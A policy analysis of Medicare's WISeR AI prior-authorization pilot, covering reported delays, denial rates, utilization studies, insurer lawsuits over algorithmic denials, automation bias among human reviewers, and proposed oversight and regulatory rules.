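Delay is also the most common complaint about WISeR, and the most widely quoted evidence for it comes from Washington state. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published in April 2026, includes data that the Washington State Hospital Association collected from 16 hospitals. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, replies to requests took an average of 15 to 20 days, compared with CMS's standard of three, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural steroid injections.

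### How much the Washington figures prove

Hospital staff who send these requests every day would notice if replies took weeks, so the survey is good evidence of a serious problem, though weaker evidence of its size.

Cantwell's report does not explain how the association chose the 16 hospitals or how many others it asked. Hospitals with the worst experiences had the most reason to answer. The association is also a party to the dispute. It "strongly opposes" AI in Medicare when the AI interferes with care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*.

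The report is also inconsistent about what the hospitals measured. It describes four to eight weeks as the time to receive approval in the text, but as the time to complete the procedure in the table beside it, which would include waiting for an opening with a surgeon. The table combines all kinds of procedures in a single row, so a quick injection and a surgically implanted nerve stimulator count alike, and it doesn't give the number of patients.

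The University of Washington's table lists approval times before WISeR of one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones, but traditional Medicare did not require approval for most of these services, including epidural injections. The listed times match the limits that Cantwell's report attributes to CMS. The hospitals may have based them on their experience with other insurers, or someone may have entered the official limits instead. If there was previously no wait for approval of an injection, the table understates the change.

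The survey also had no comparison hospitals. If a shortage of pain specialists had lengthened waits in Oregon too, the survey would not have detected it. But such shortages rarely double or quadruple waiting times within four months, so WISeR probably caused much of the increase.

Michael Edgerly, the retired mail carrier, waited more than seven weeks for approval of his injection. It came on March 30, so his clinic must have applied by early February. The first decision, which should have taken three days, was a denial on March 4. About half of his wait came before that decision, and the rest came while his doctor fought it. He offered to pay for the injection himself but was refused while the dispute continued. Enforcing the three-day deadline would have shortened only the first half of the wait, though better records from the clinic or a better first review might have prevented the second.

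### Why the contractor reports much shorter waits

Virtix Health, which handles Washington's requests, however, reports in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its average turnaround peaked at 8.97 days in the first weeks and fell to 0.51 days by week 11, around the middle of March. The University of Washington reported its waits of 15 to 20 days a month later.

Both could be accurate if they measured different periods. The contractor's figure excludes any time the request spends with the claims processor and stops at the decision, whereas the doctor must also wait for a tracking number to put on the claim. If the contractor dismisses a request as incomplete, its count may start over and leave out the time the patient has already waited.

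An average can also hide long waits. If software approves 95 of 100 requests immediately and the other five take 10 days each, the average wait is only half a day. Those five would include most of the doubtful cases, where a delay is most likely to end in a denial.

CMS gave a similar figure, telling House Democrats that early data showed turnaround times from "within a single day to approximately three days". In a June 22 letter (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026), Rep. Suzan DelBene and 30 colleagues objected that this seemed to cover only the contractor's decision and not the tracking number. They asked for the average, median and spread of waiting times at each stage in each state.

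They also asked about conversations between the treating doctor and a contractor's clinician, which CMS offers after a denial. Doctors had reported spending up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule one, then waiting a week or more for it. Neither delay would count in the contractor's turnaround time.

The letter requested the numbers of approvals, denials, dismissals and reversals, and the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid for. It set a deadline of July 15. No answer from CMS appears to be public.

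### Reports from the other five states

Internal records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit confirm that the delays extended beyond Washington. In status reports from the first months, Medicare's claims processors noted many requests that contractors had not answered within 72 hours, including one that had waited 83 days. One case reveals little about the typical wait, but it shows that CMS had no reliable way to stop a request from getting lost.

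In March, doctors and their staff in Ohio used a feedback form about Innovaccer to describe waits of weeks. One had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Another had watched three patients cry while they waited for cement to stabilize fractured vertebrae. People with complaints are more likely to fill out such forms, but the timing fits CMS's finding in February that Innovaccer's portal was not working.

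The Arizona Daily Star reports that Sen. Ruben Gallego's office had heard of unexplained denials and of doctors who resubmitted requests several times before getting approval. CMS had found in February that Arizona's contractor had not sent any decision letters, which may explain these reports. Abe Sutton of CMS responded that "early implementation comes with operational adjustments" and promised to correct inappropriate barriers to care.

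Bill Curry, the Oklahoma rancher, learned of the new requirement only after driving to Oklahoma City in February. Tahir reports that he drove back about a month later for his injection. Medicare covered the treatment, so his case would look like a success in a table of approvals, even though he had another month of back pain and wasted a five-hour round trip.

*Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026) describes a doctor in central Washington whose claim was denied by the claims processor after Virtix had approved the request. If this happens often, WISeR doesn't give doctors the main benefit it offers them, which is knowing in advance that Medicare will pay. DelBene asked in her letter how often it happens.

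### How many requests contractors deny

The available counts conflict. EFF reports that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) uses the same release of about 1,000 pages but reports 5,944 denials by two contractors over three months. Either EFF or Terzo may have misread a table, or they may have used reports that cover different weeks. CMS could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its totals.

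Approval rates are more useful than totals, and they differ widely between states. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests on the first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

The Texas figures have two possible meanings. Cohere may have refused 38 percent of requests at first and later approved more than half of those, which would mean many patients waited for care that met the criteria. Or software may have approved 62 percent of requests and physicians another 22 percent before anyone received a denial, which would be close to the division of labor CMS intended. In both cases, about 16 percent of requests remained unapproved.

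Medicare Advantage plans deny a much smaller share of requests, but they review nearly every kind of care, including many services that hardly anyone disputes. CMS chose the services WISeR reviews because it suspected waste, so WISeR's defenders would expect a higher denial rate. The gap between Washington and Texas is harder to explain, because both contractors must apply Medicare's coverage criteria. Doctors in Washington could be ordering more doubtful care or keeping poorer records, or Virtix could be reading the criteria more strictly. CMS evidently had some concern about the last possibility when it questioned the company's denial patterns in March.

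Exemptions will soon make denial rates harder to compare over time. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) announced exemptions for doctors with approval rates of at least 80 percent, below CMS's usual threshold of 90 percent. As exempt doctors stop sending requests, the remaining requests will come from doctors who had more denials. Virtix's denial rate could then rise even if its reviews became more lenient.

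### What happened to the use of care

The best evidence on WISeR's effect comes from the first study to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country, which Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published in *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database drawn from more than 300 million patient records, to track the targeted services in traditional Medicare from two years before the pilot began to six months after.

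Epidural injections fell 15 percent relative to trends in other states, and the other targeted services fell about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports the changes behind those estimates in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere |
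|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but postponed | −2% | +5% |

For every 100 injections before the pilot, the pilot states later had 93. They would have had 114 if injections had grown as they did elsewhere, so the actual number was 18 percent lower than expected. The researchers' estimate is slightly smaller, at 15 percent, because they compared monthly trends rather than two totals. Much of the estimated effect is therefore growth that did not happen, rather than a fall from the earlier level.

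The postponed services are a useful check, because anything other than WISeR that reduced care in the six states, such as bad weather or a staff shortage, should have reduced them too. Neprash and Barnett found no statistically significant change in these services, but by the same calculation, use was still about 7 percent lower than the trend elsewhere would predict. That may be chance, but if it was a general decline in the pilot states, it would account for roughly a third of WISeR's apparent effect. Confusion could also have contributed, since doctors who had seen only the original list may have thought that the postponed services needed approval.

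Patients who crossed state lines are another possible source of error. Terzo notes that WISeR's rules depend on where care takes place, and Yaver mentions patients who planned to seek treatment outside the pilot states. If the database assigned those treatments to the state where they took place, each one would have lowered the count in a pilot state and raised it elsewhere. Few patients with severe back pain are likely to travel that far, so the error is probably small.

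The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank only from 21 percent to 18. Neprash and Barnett suggest that the contractors fixed early problems, that doctors learned what the reviewers wanted, or both. Some patients may also have received injections in May that they had wanted in February (Curry's one-month delay is a small example), which would raise the second-quarter count.

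If the decline in injections keeps shrinking, it would be harder for critics to argue that WISeR keeps large numbers of patients from getting injections, and for CMS to argue that it prevents much waste. Barnett raised this possibility in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), asking whether the extra work is worthwhile for what might be "relatively little change in who gets care".

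The study cannot show whether the missing care was needed, as Neprash acknowledges. The patients who went without injections could have been people whose scans showed nothing pressing on a nerve, people like Edgerly whose doctors gave up sooner, or both. To find out, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denied and abandoned requests without knowing what the contractor had decided. They would also need to review a sample of approved requests, because approving useless injections is also a mistake.

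### Whether Medicare has saved money

Neprash and Barnett measured how much care patients received, not what Medicare spent. The records released to EFF include CMS actuaries' estimates of WISeR's potential impact, but these are forecasts, not measurements of what the pilot has saved. CMS should have had the information for a first estimate of actual savings since the summer, when the period for settling contractors' first-quarter payments ended.

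How much Medicare saves when use falls depends partly on why it fell. Suppose doctors in one area would normally have given 1,000 injections at $800 each, but gave only 850. Medicare would avoid $120,000 in spending. If Innovaccer denied all 150 of the missing injections and earned $194 for each, as in the earlier example, it would receive $29,100 and Medicare would keep $90,900. If doctors never requested those 150 because the paperwork discouraged them, Innovaccer would earn nothing for them and Medicare would keep the full $120,000.

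Medicare would then have to subtract the cost of running the pilot and of any care that replaces the injections. One $24,000 operation would cancel the savings from 30 injections. Medicare's accounts would not include hospitals' costs of handling requests, although the Washington hospitals reported adding staff and hours to do so. A program could therefore save Medicare money while raising the total cost of health care.

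### Denials and appeals in health plans

Critics of WISeR often cite the record of Medicare Advantage plans, which have used prior authorization for much longer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives the total number of decisions, and a headline that Terzo links to puts that year's denials at 4.1 million. These figures imply that plans denied just under 8 percent of requests, up from 6.4 percent in 2023.

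KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a higher denial rate for 2025, at least one in eight standard requests. That figure also covers Medicaid managed care and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplaces, and it excludes urgent requests, so it does not prove that Medicare Advantage plans became stricter. Rates varied widely between insurers.

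Patients and doctors win most of the appeals they file. In June 2026 the health department's inspector general reported that Medicare Advantage plans had overturned nearly all appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. DelBene's letter gives the share as 95 percent of denied requests, but the figure covers only denials that were appealed.

Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* covers one of the insurer's Medicare contracts. In 2025 the plan received 42,983 standard prior authorization requests and denied 2,461 of them, or 6 percent. Patients or doctors appealed 152 of the denials, and the plan reversed 147 of those, or 97 percent.

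It would be wrong to conclude that 97 percent of the denials were mistakes. Nobody appealed the other 2,309, so the reversals reveal nothing certain about them. The overall error rate depends on how many of those were wrong:

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 2,461 denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 6% |
| 10 percent | 378 | 15% |
| 50 percent | about 1,300 | 53% |

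All three rows are consistent with the same 97 percent reversal rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were mistaken is probably far below 97 percent. Even the first row counts every reversal as a mistake, although a plan may reverse a reasonable denial after the doctor sends a missing test result.

A plan cannot cite its 2,309 unchallenged denials as evidence that patients agreed with them. Some patients may not have known that they could appeal, and some may have recovered, paid for the care themselves or died. According to the headline that Terzo links to, nobody appealed nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials, while Howie gives the share as 82 percent.

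A reversal rate as high as 95 percent still suggests a problem with nursing-facility denials. Plans decide the first round of appeals themselves, so if they reverse almost every denial that is appealed, their first reviews are probably missing evidence that was in the file or that they should have requested. Only a sample of all denials, like the inspector general's from 2022, would show how often this happens.

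KFF adds that insurers report these figures for whole contracts, which may contain several plans, and do not break them down by service. A regulator who saw an overall denial rate of 6 percent could not tell whether the insurer denied rehabilitation stays five times as often as knee scans. CMS is testing more detailed reporting this year.

Appeals will be an even less reliable way to judge WISeR. Few doctors are likely to risk treating a patient first in order to appeal, so a small number of appeals would be weak evidence that its decisions are accurate. Resubmissions are more informative, especially if CMS reports what the doctor added the second time.

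### What caused the delays

Complaints about WISeR usually mix three possible causes that would each need a different remedy: the prior authorization requirement, a rushed launch, and the AI.

| Possible cause | What the evidence should look like | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization itself | Waits and extra work continue after the contractors fix their systems | Total waiting time for each month, compared with Medicare's older approval programs |
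| The rushed launch | Waits are longest at first and follow portal failures and backlogs | Waiting times for each contractor, matched with dates of outages and repairs |
| The AI | Delays and reversals are concentrated in cases the software misjudged | The software's recommendation in each case, the clinician's decision and the final result |

The best-documented problems are with the launch. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it. According to EFF, Innovaccer warned about a month before the start that its software would not be complete or fully tested, and blamed changing requirements and a lack of time. CMS refused to postpone. The contractors in New Jersey and Arizona described similar strain in their replies to CMS. Virtix's own figures show a sharp improvement after the first weeks.

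Ohio doctors reported waiting for weeks, but AI may not have caused the delays. Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. If it did, no algorithm was judging medical necessity during that time, and no clinician was confirming denials. The delays must then have come from the portal, the paperwork or the exchange of messages with the claims processor, unless the automatic approvals had ended before the doctors complained.

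Ohio's experience doesn't rule out AI as a cause of delays or denials in other states. A system that overlooks a line about physical therapy could cause a wrongful denial, a resubmission and weeks of delay, and the doctor would see only a letter about insufficient records. Software could also shorten waits by approving clear cases immediately. According to PYMNTS, Cohere's chief medical officer says most approved requests in Texas receive a same-day response, and software approvals may be part of the reason. The published figures do not separate these effects, because they do not show which requests the software handled or what it recommended.

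Prior authorization itself must account for some of the burden, because even a perfect system would require someone to collect the records, send them and wait for an answer. Use of other targeted services fell and was still down almost as much in the second quarter, which suggests that part of WISeR's effect will outlast the launch problems. But a lasting drop in use could come from better decisions as well as from obstruction.

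CMS could separate the causes by randomly assigning requests in one state to three groups. Clinicians would review the first group with the software's help, and similar clinicians would review the second without it. Requests in the third group would not need approval, but CMS would later examine a sample of the records. Comparing the first two groups would show what the AI adds, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of prior authorization. Repeating the test once the portals worked properly would keep launch problems from distorting the results.

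The cause of the delays matters most if WISeR grows. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding services that might need urgent approval, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport, according to EFF. If poor preparation caused most of the delays, a slower launch might make some of those additions workable, but if the approval process itself causes them, even the three days CMS allows could be too long for some patients.

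## Whether human review restrains an AI system

CMS responds to concerns about WISeR's software by saying that a clinician reviews each denial, and many health plans have promised the same safeguard. But plaintiffs suing two large insurers allege that doctors' approval became a formality, and experiments suggest that even careful reviewers miss some of a computer's errors.

### Cigna's bulk denials

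In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna were rejecting claims in large batches using software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients sued that July. They allege that the software picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that doctors then denied payment without opening the patients' files. The doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

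At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one doctor.

PxDx seems closer to rule-based software than to modern AI, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". PxDx also dealt with bills for past care, not prior authorization. But Cigna's defense would apply to any software. The company argued that its medical directors made the decisions, because PxDx let them review each claim and approve or deny it.

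A federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity. In the judge's view, Cigna could not read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

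At that stage the judge had to assume that most of the allegations were true, so the ruling is better evidence of what counts as a doctor's decision than of what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna also showed that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six patients. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80 percent of appealed Cigna denials were overturned, but that figure excludes patients who never appealed.

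Two named patients remain in the case. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut. They proposed giving the patients until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

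### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute at UnitedHealth is partly about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Such a model might recommend seven days for the woman with the broken hip.

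The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff had more freedom in each case. Even so, a reviewer who expects to be punished for disagreeing with the prediction has little authority, even if she has plenty of time to review the case.

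The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the share of appealed denials that patients won, although the complaint also says only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court has yet to rule on whether it does. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the company wrote in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not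 have to hand over the source code or data.

The personnel records may be the most useful of these, because they could show what happened to staff who departed from the prediction. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the patients' account, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or separate the software's effect from that of new managers and targets.

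The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that prices matter because the patients say they overpaid for insurance that was supposed to include review by clinicians. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

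### Why careful reviewers accept bad advice

A reviewer with enough time and authority may still trust the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, this bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the software did not mention it.

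If Innovaccer's software wrongly reported that the Ohio man had not tried physical therapy, a clinician would commit the first error by confirming the denial despite having seen the therapist's notes, and the second by confirming it after reading only a summary that left out the therapy.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

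*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that showed the same pattern. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

Newer work finds smaller effects in some settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of pure automation bias of about 7 percent among pathologists who formed their own view before considering the AI's. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, though the researchers warn that they may have had too few to detect a change. The errors did seem to become more severe.

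The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the others used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. This suggests that clinicians may be less prone to automation bias than casual test subjects, but a clinician with a daily quota of denials has much the same incentive to hurry as the online workers.

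Evidence from real clinics is also encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, those physicians met their patients, while an insurance reviewer has only the file and may rely on the software's summary of it.

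The design of the reviewer's screen could matter as much as the reviewer's character. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when each correction took extra effort. If confirming a denial takes one click and overruling it requires a written justification, a tired reviewer will tend to confirm. Cantwell's demand that a person write the explanation for every denial would make confirming a denial take more effort, unless a language model drafts the text.

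Other remedies are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the software's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, so a link to the page that records the physical therapy may help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph of reasoning. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a randomized study of clinicians, found that hiding the software's advice when the software was uncertain reduced harm overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there.

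None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, so they don't establish an error rate for WISeR or health plans. But they make it unsafe to assume that having a clinician present is enough to catch most wrong recommendations.

### Four rules for oversight

A law could define the "meaningful" oversight that Cantwell wants in at least four ways.

| Rule | Main cost | How it can become a formality |
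|---|---|---|
| A person signs each denial | Seconds per case | The reviewer signs whole batches without opening the files |
| A qualified clinician examines the whole record | Several minutes or more of an expert's time | The clinician opens the record but relies on the software's summary |
| The clinician decides before seeing the AI's recommendation | A full review, plus extra cases to disguise the recommendation | The clinician enters a hasty first answer and changes it to match the software |
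| Auditors check samples afterward | A full review of a few cases, too late for many of the patients | The company picks the auditor or the sample, or ignores the results |

A signature identifies someone to hold responsible. Patrick and Adamala propose that a physician sign off before an algorithm's denial takes effect, but they pair this with independent audits. Without the audits, a company's physicians could comply by doing what Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

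Requiring a qualified clinician to examine the whole record is much closer to what patients probably imagine when an insurer promises human review. It would help most when the decisive fact is in a part of the record the software did not analyze. But it is expensive, especially if the reviewer must know the relevant specialty, and it does not remove automation bias, because the clinician knows what the software recommended.

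Having the clinician decide first addresses that bias directly. But if software approves the easy requests and sends people only those it would deny, the clinician can infer the software's recommendation from receiving the file. To prevent this, the company would have to mix in requests that the software would approve. Clinicians who decide first may also give the software's advice too little weight. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to change their first judgment even when the AI was right.

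Audits come too late to help a patient who needed care last month, but they measure whether the other rules work. They cost little because a modest random sample is enough.

A full review of every denial, combined with independent audits, is probably the best value. Health plans could reserve blind review for a random sample, where it would also show how often clinicians reach the software's answer without seeing it.

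### How workload changes the result

Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests, and its software approves 800 and recommends denying 200, 60 of them wrongly. If the reviewers catch 20 percent of those errors, 48 wrong denials stand, compared with 12 if they catch 80 percent.

The difference depends partly on how much time reviewers spend on each case. Court staff typically spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Physicians in a 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each written diagnostic case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A long medical record might take longer. The table assumes that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time, though no study has measured what share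 of errors they catch in insurance reviews.

| Minutes per case | Reviewing time for 200 cases | Assumed share of errors caught | Wrong denials that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20% | 48 |
| 4 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 40% | 36 |
| 12 | 40 hours | 80% | 12 |

One clinician could finish the two-minute reviews in a day, while the 12-minute reviews would take a week. The additional 33 hours and 20 minutes would prevent 36 wrong denials, or about one for every 56 minutes of extra work. If a clinician costs $150 an hour, that is about $139 for each wrong denial prevented, much less than the cost of an $800 injection or three weeks of rehabilitation.

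But the company pays for reviewing that mostly benefits the patient. A WISeR contractor that spent $5,000 on the extra reviewing time could also lose $194 for each wrong denial it caught, as in the Ohio example, or $6,984 for all 36. It would lose that money only when the doctor would otherwise have given up, but those are the cases in which the patient most needs a careful reviewer.

Workload can also undermine a good rule without anyone breaking it. If requests double and the plan hires no one, clinicians still review every denial but have six minutes per case instead of 12.

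More time may not be enough. In the mammogram experiment, suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, the same 30 percent as in this example. Reviewers who did as well as the very experienced radiologists would still fail to correct about 33 of the 60 wrong denials. If the software improved and were wrong only once in 50 recommendations, reviewers might become less alert because they would almost never find an error.

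### Mistakes that no denial reveals

A clinician who reviews denials does not see requests that are waiting in a queue or that the software has returned as incomplete, though both can deprive a patient of timely care. A plan could even report fewer denials by asking for more documents instead of recommending denial. If the patient then gave up, the clinician would have no denial to review.

Wrongful approvals also go unreviewed. If 5 percent of the 800 approvals in the example were mistaken, 40 patients would receive care that did not meet the criteria, some of it risky. In October 2026, six employers, including Kraft Heinz and Ralph Lauren, sued UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Their plans are self-insured, so the employers pay for the care and an insurer only administers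 the claims. The insurer may have less reason to refuse a doubtful bill when it is not spending its own money.

Reviewing cases one at a time also hides patterns. In *FairCare Verification* (2026), a memo on AI in Medicaid, the Federation of American Scientists points out that harm from algorithms often shows up only in group statistics. A clinician could reasonably justify each of 50 shortened stays without noticing that most of the patients lived alone or had a disability. The memo proposes nurse-led audit teams to examine how the system treats groups of patients.

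### Approving automatically and reviewing only denials

Many insurers and CMS favor letting software approve requests on its own while a person reviews the denials. In the example, this would reduce the number of reviews from 1,000 to 200. At 12 minutes per review, it would save 160 hours, and 800 patients would get an immediate answer. Reviewers would focus on denials, where mistakes usually do more harm. For most services in traditional Medicare, a wrongful approval has the same result as not requiring prior authorization.

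Adding a person doesn't always improve accuracy, either. In the 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Models have since improved a great deal, so requiring a person to check every approval could add delay and even a few errors.

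The objections are strongest where an unnecessary treatment is dangerous or someone has a motive to order it. A doctor who learns which phrases trigger automatic approval can put them in every file, perhaps with the help of another AI system. A plan can also adjust the software to approve less and rely on hurried clinicians to confirm the additional denials. Those clinicians would then see only cases the software had marked as doubtful, and might come to expect a denial.

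Random audits of approvals would address much of this without delaying most patients. Plans could also exclude high-risk procedures from automatic approval and treat every delay or request for more records as a reviewable decision. With those additions, automatic approval looks safer than a rule requiring the same clinicians to review all 1,000 requests with less time for each.

### What an outsider could measure

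The Federation of American Scientists observes that patients, doctors and regulators often cannot tell whether meaningful oversight took place. Four kinds of figures would help them judge this, though a company could make any one kind look good.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: how often clinicians reject the software's recommended denials | Clinicians almost never disagree | Very accurate software also produces few overrides |
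| Time per case | Many denials take less than a minute | An open file does not prove that anyone read it |
| Reversal rate on appeal or resubmission | Reviewers often change their minds when they see the same evidence again | Few patients appeal, and some send new records |
| Reviewers' qualifications | Clinicians decide cases far outside their specialty | An expert with no time can still miss the decisive page |

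The example shows that the override rate needs to be paired with another measure, because it can be the same whether reviewers miss most of the software's mistakes or catch them all. Reviewers who catch 12 of 60 wrong recommendations overrule the software in 6 percent of the 200 cases. If the software made only 12 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, the override rate would also be 6 percent.

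Independent clinicians could tell the two cases apart by auditing a random sample of 50 of the 188 denials that stood. They would expect to find about 13 wrong denials in the first case and none in the second. At 20 minutes per denial, the audit would take less than 17 hours.

Regulators should ask for the distribution of time per case as well as the average, since a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. They should also ask how many cases each clinician handles in a day and whether pay or discipline depends on agreeing with the software, which the UnitedHealth plaintiffs are trying to find out.

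A regulator could also test reviewers by placing practice files with deliberately wrong recommendations among their ordinary work. If reviewers caught 10 of 50, the regulator would know that they catch about 20 percent of such errors, without waiting for patients to appeal.

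## The rules health plans already face, and who should set new ones

Whether a regulator can demand such figures depends on who covers the patient. CMS supervises Medicare Advantage plans, states regulate the insurers they license, and the Department of Labor oversees most private employers' plans. Two patients with the same injury can therefore have quite different rights, even when their requests go through the same software.

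### Medicare Advantage

The woman with the broken hip has relatively clear protections, because a 2023 CMS regulation sets out how Medicare Advantage plans must judge medical necessity. Her plan must decide whether she needs the rehabilitation based on her medical history, her doctor's recommendation and her clinical notes. KFF explains that the plan cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. The professional who reviews a denial must have expertise in the relevant field of medicine. The plan also can't add stricter criteria where Medicare's are complete.

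In a February 2024 memo, CMS told plans how these rules apply to AI. A plan may use software to help with a decision, but the plan remains responsible for following the coverage rules. In one example, which closely resembles the hip patient's case, software predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The plan cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone and has to look at her current condition first. If the software predicted seven days, the plan could end coverage on the seventh day only if it found that she no longer needed daily skilled care. CMS also warned plans not to let a tool change the coverage criteria as it learns from new data.

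These rules cover the basis for a decision in detail but include little about the reviewer's work. They set no minimum time for a review and don't require plans to report how often clinicians reject the software's advice. Since January 2026, a separate regulation has required plans to give a specific reason for each denial and to answer standard requests within seven days. A reason such as "She no longer needs daily skilled care" would be specific enough, so the patient might never learn that software had suggested it.

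The Biden administration proposed further rules in 2024 on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize them. The existing rules are CMS regulations and guidance, so a later administration could weaken them without a vote in Congress.

### The Timely Access bill

The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which Cantwell and Murray cosponsor, would put some prior authorization rules for Medicare Advantage into law. Plans would have to accept requests electronically and report how often they require approval, deny requests and reverse denials. The bill would also confirm that CMS can set deadlines, including for real-time answers on services that plans routinely approve.

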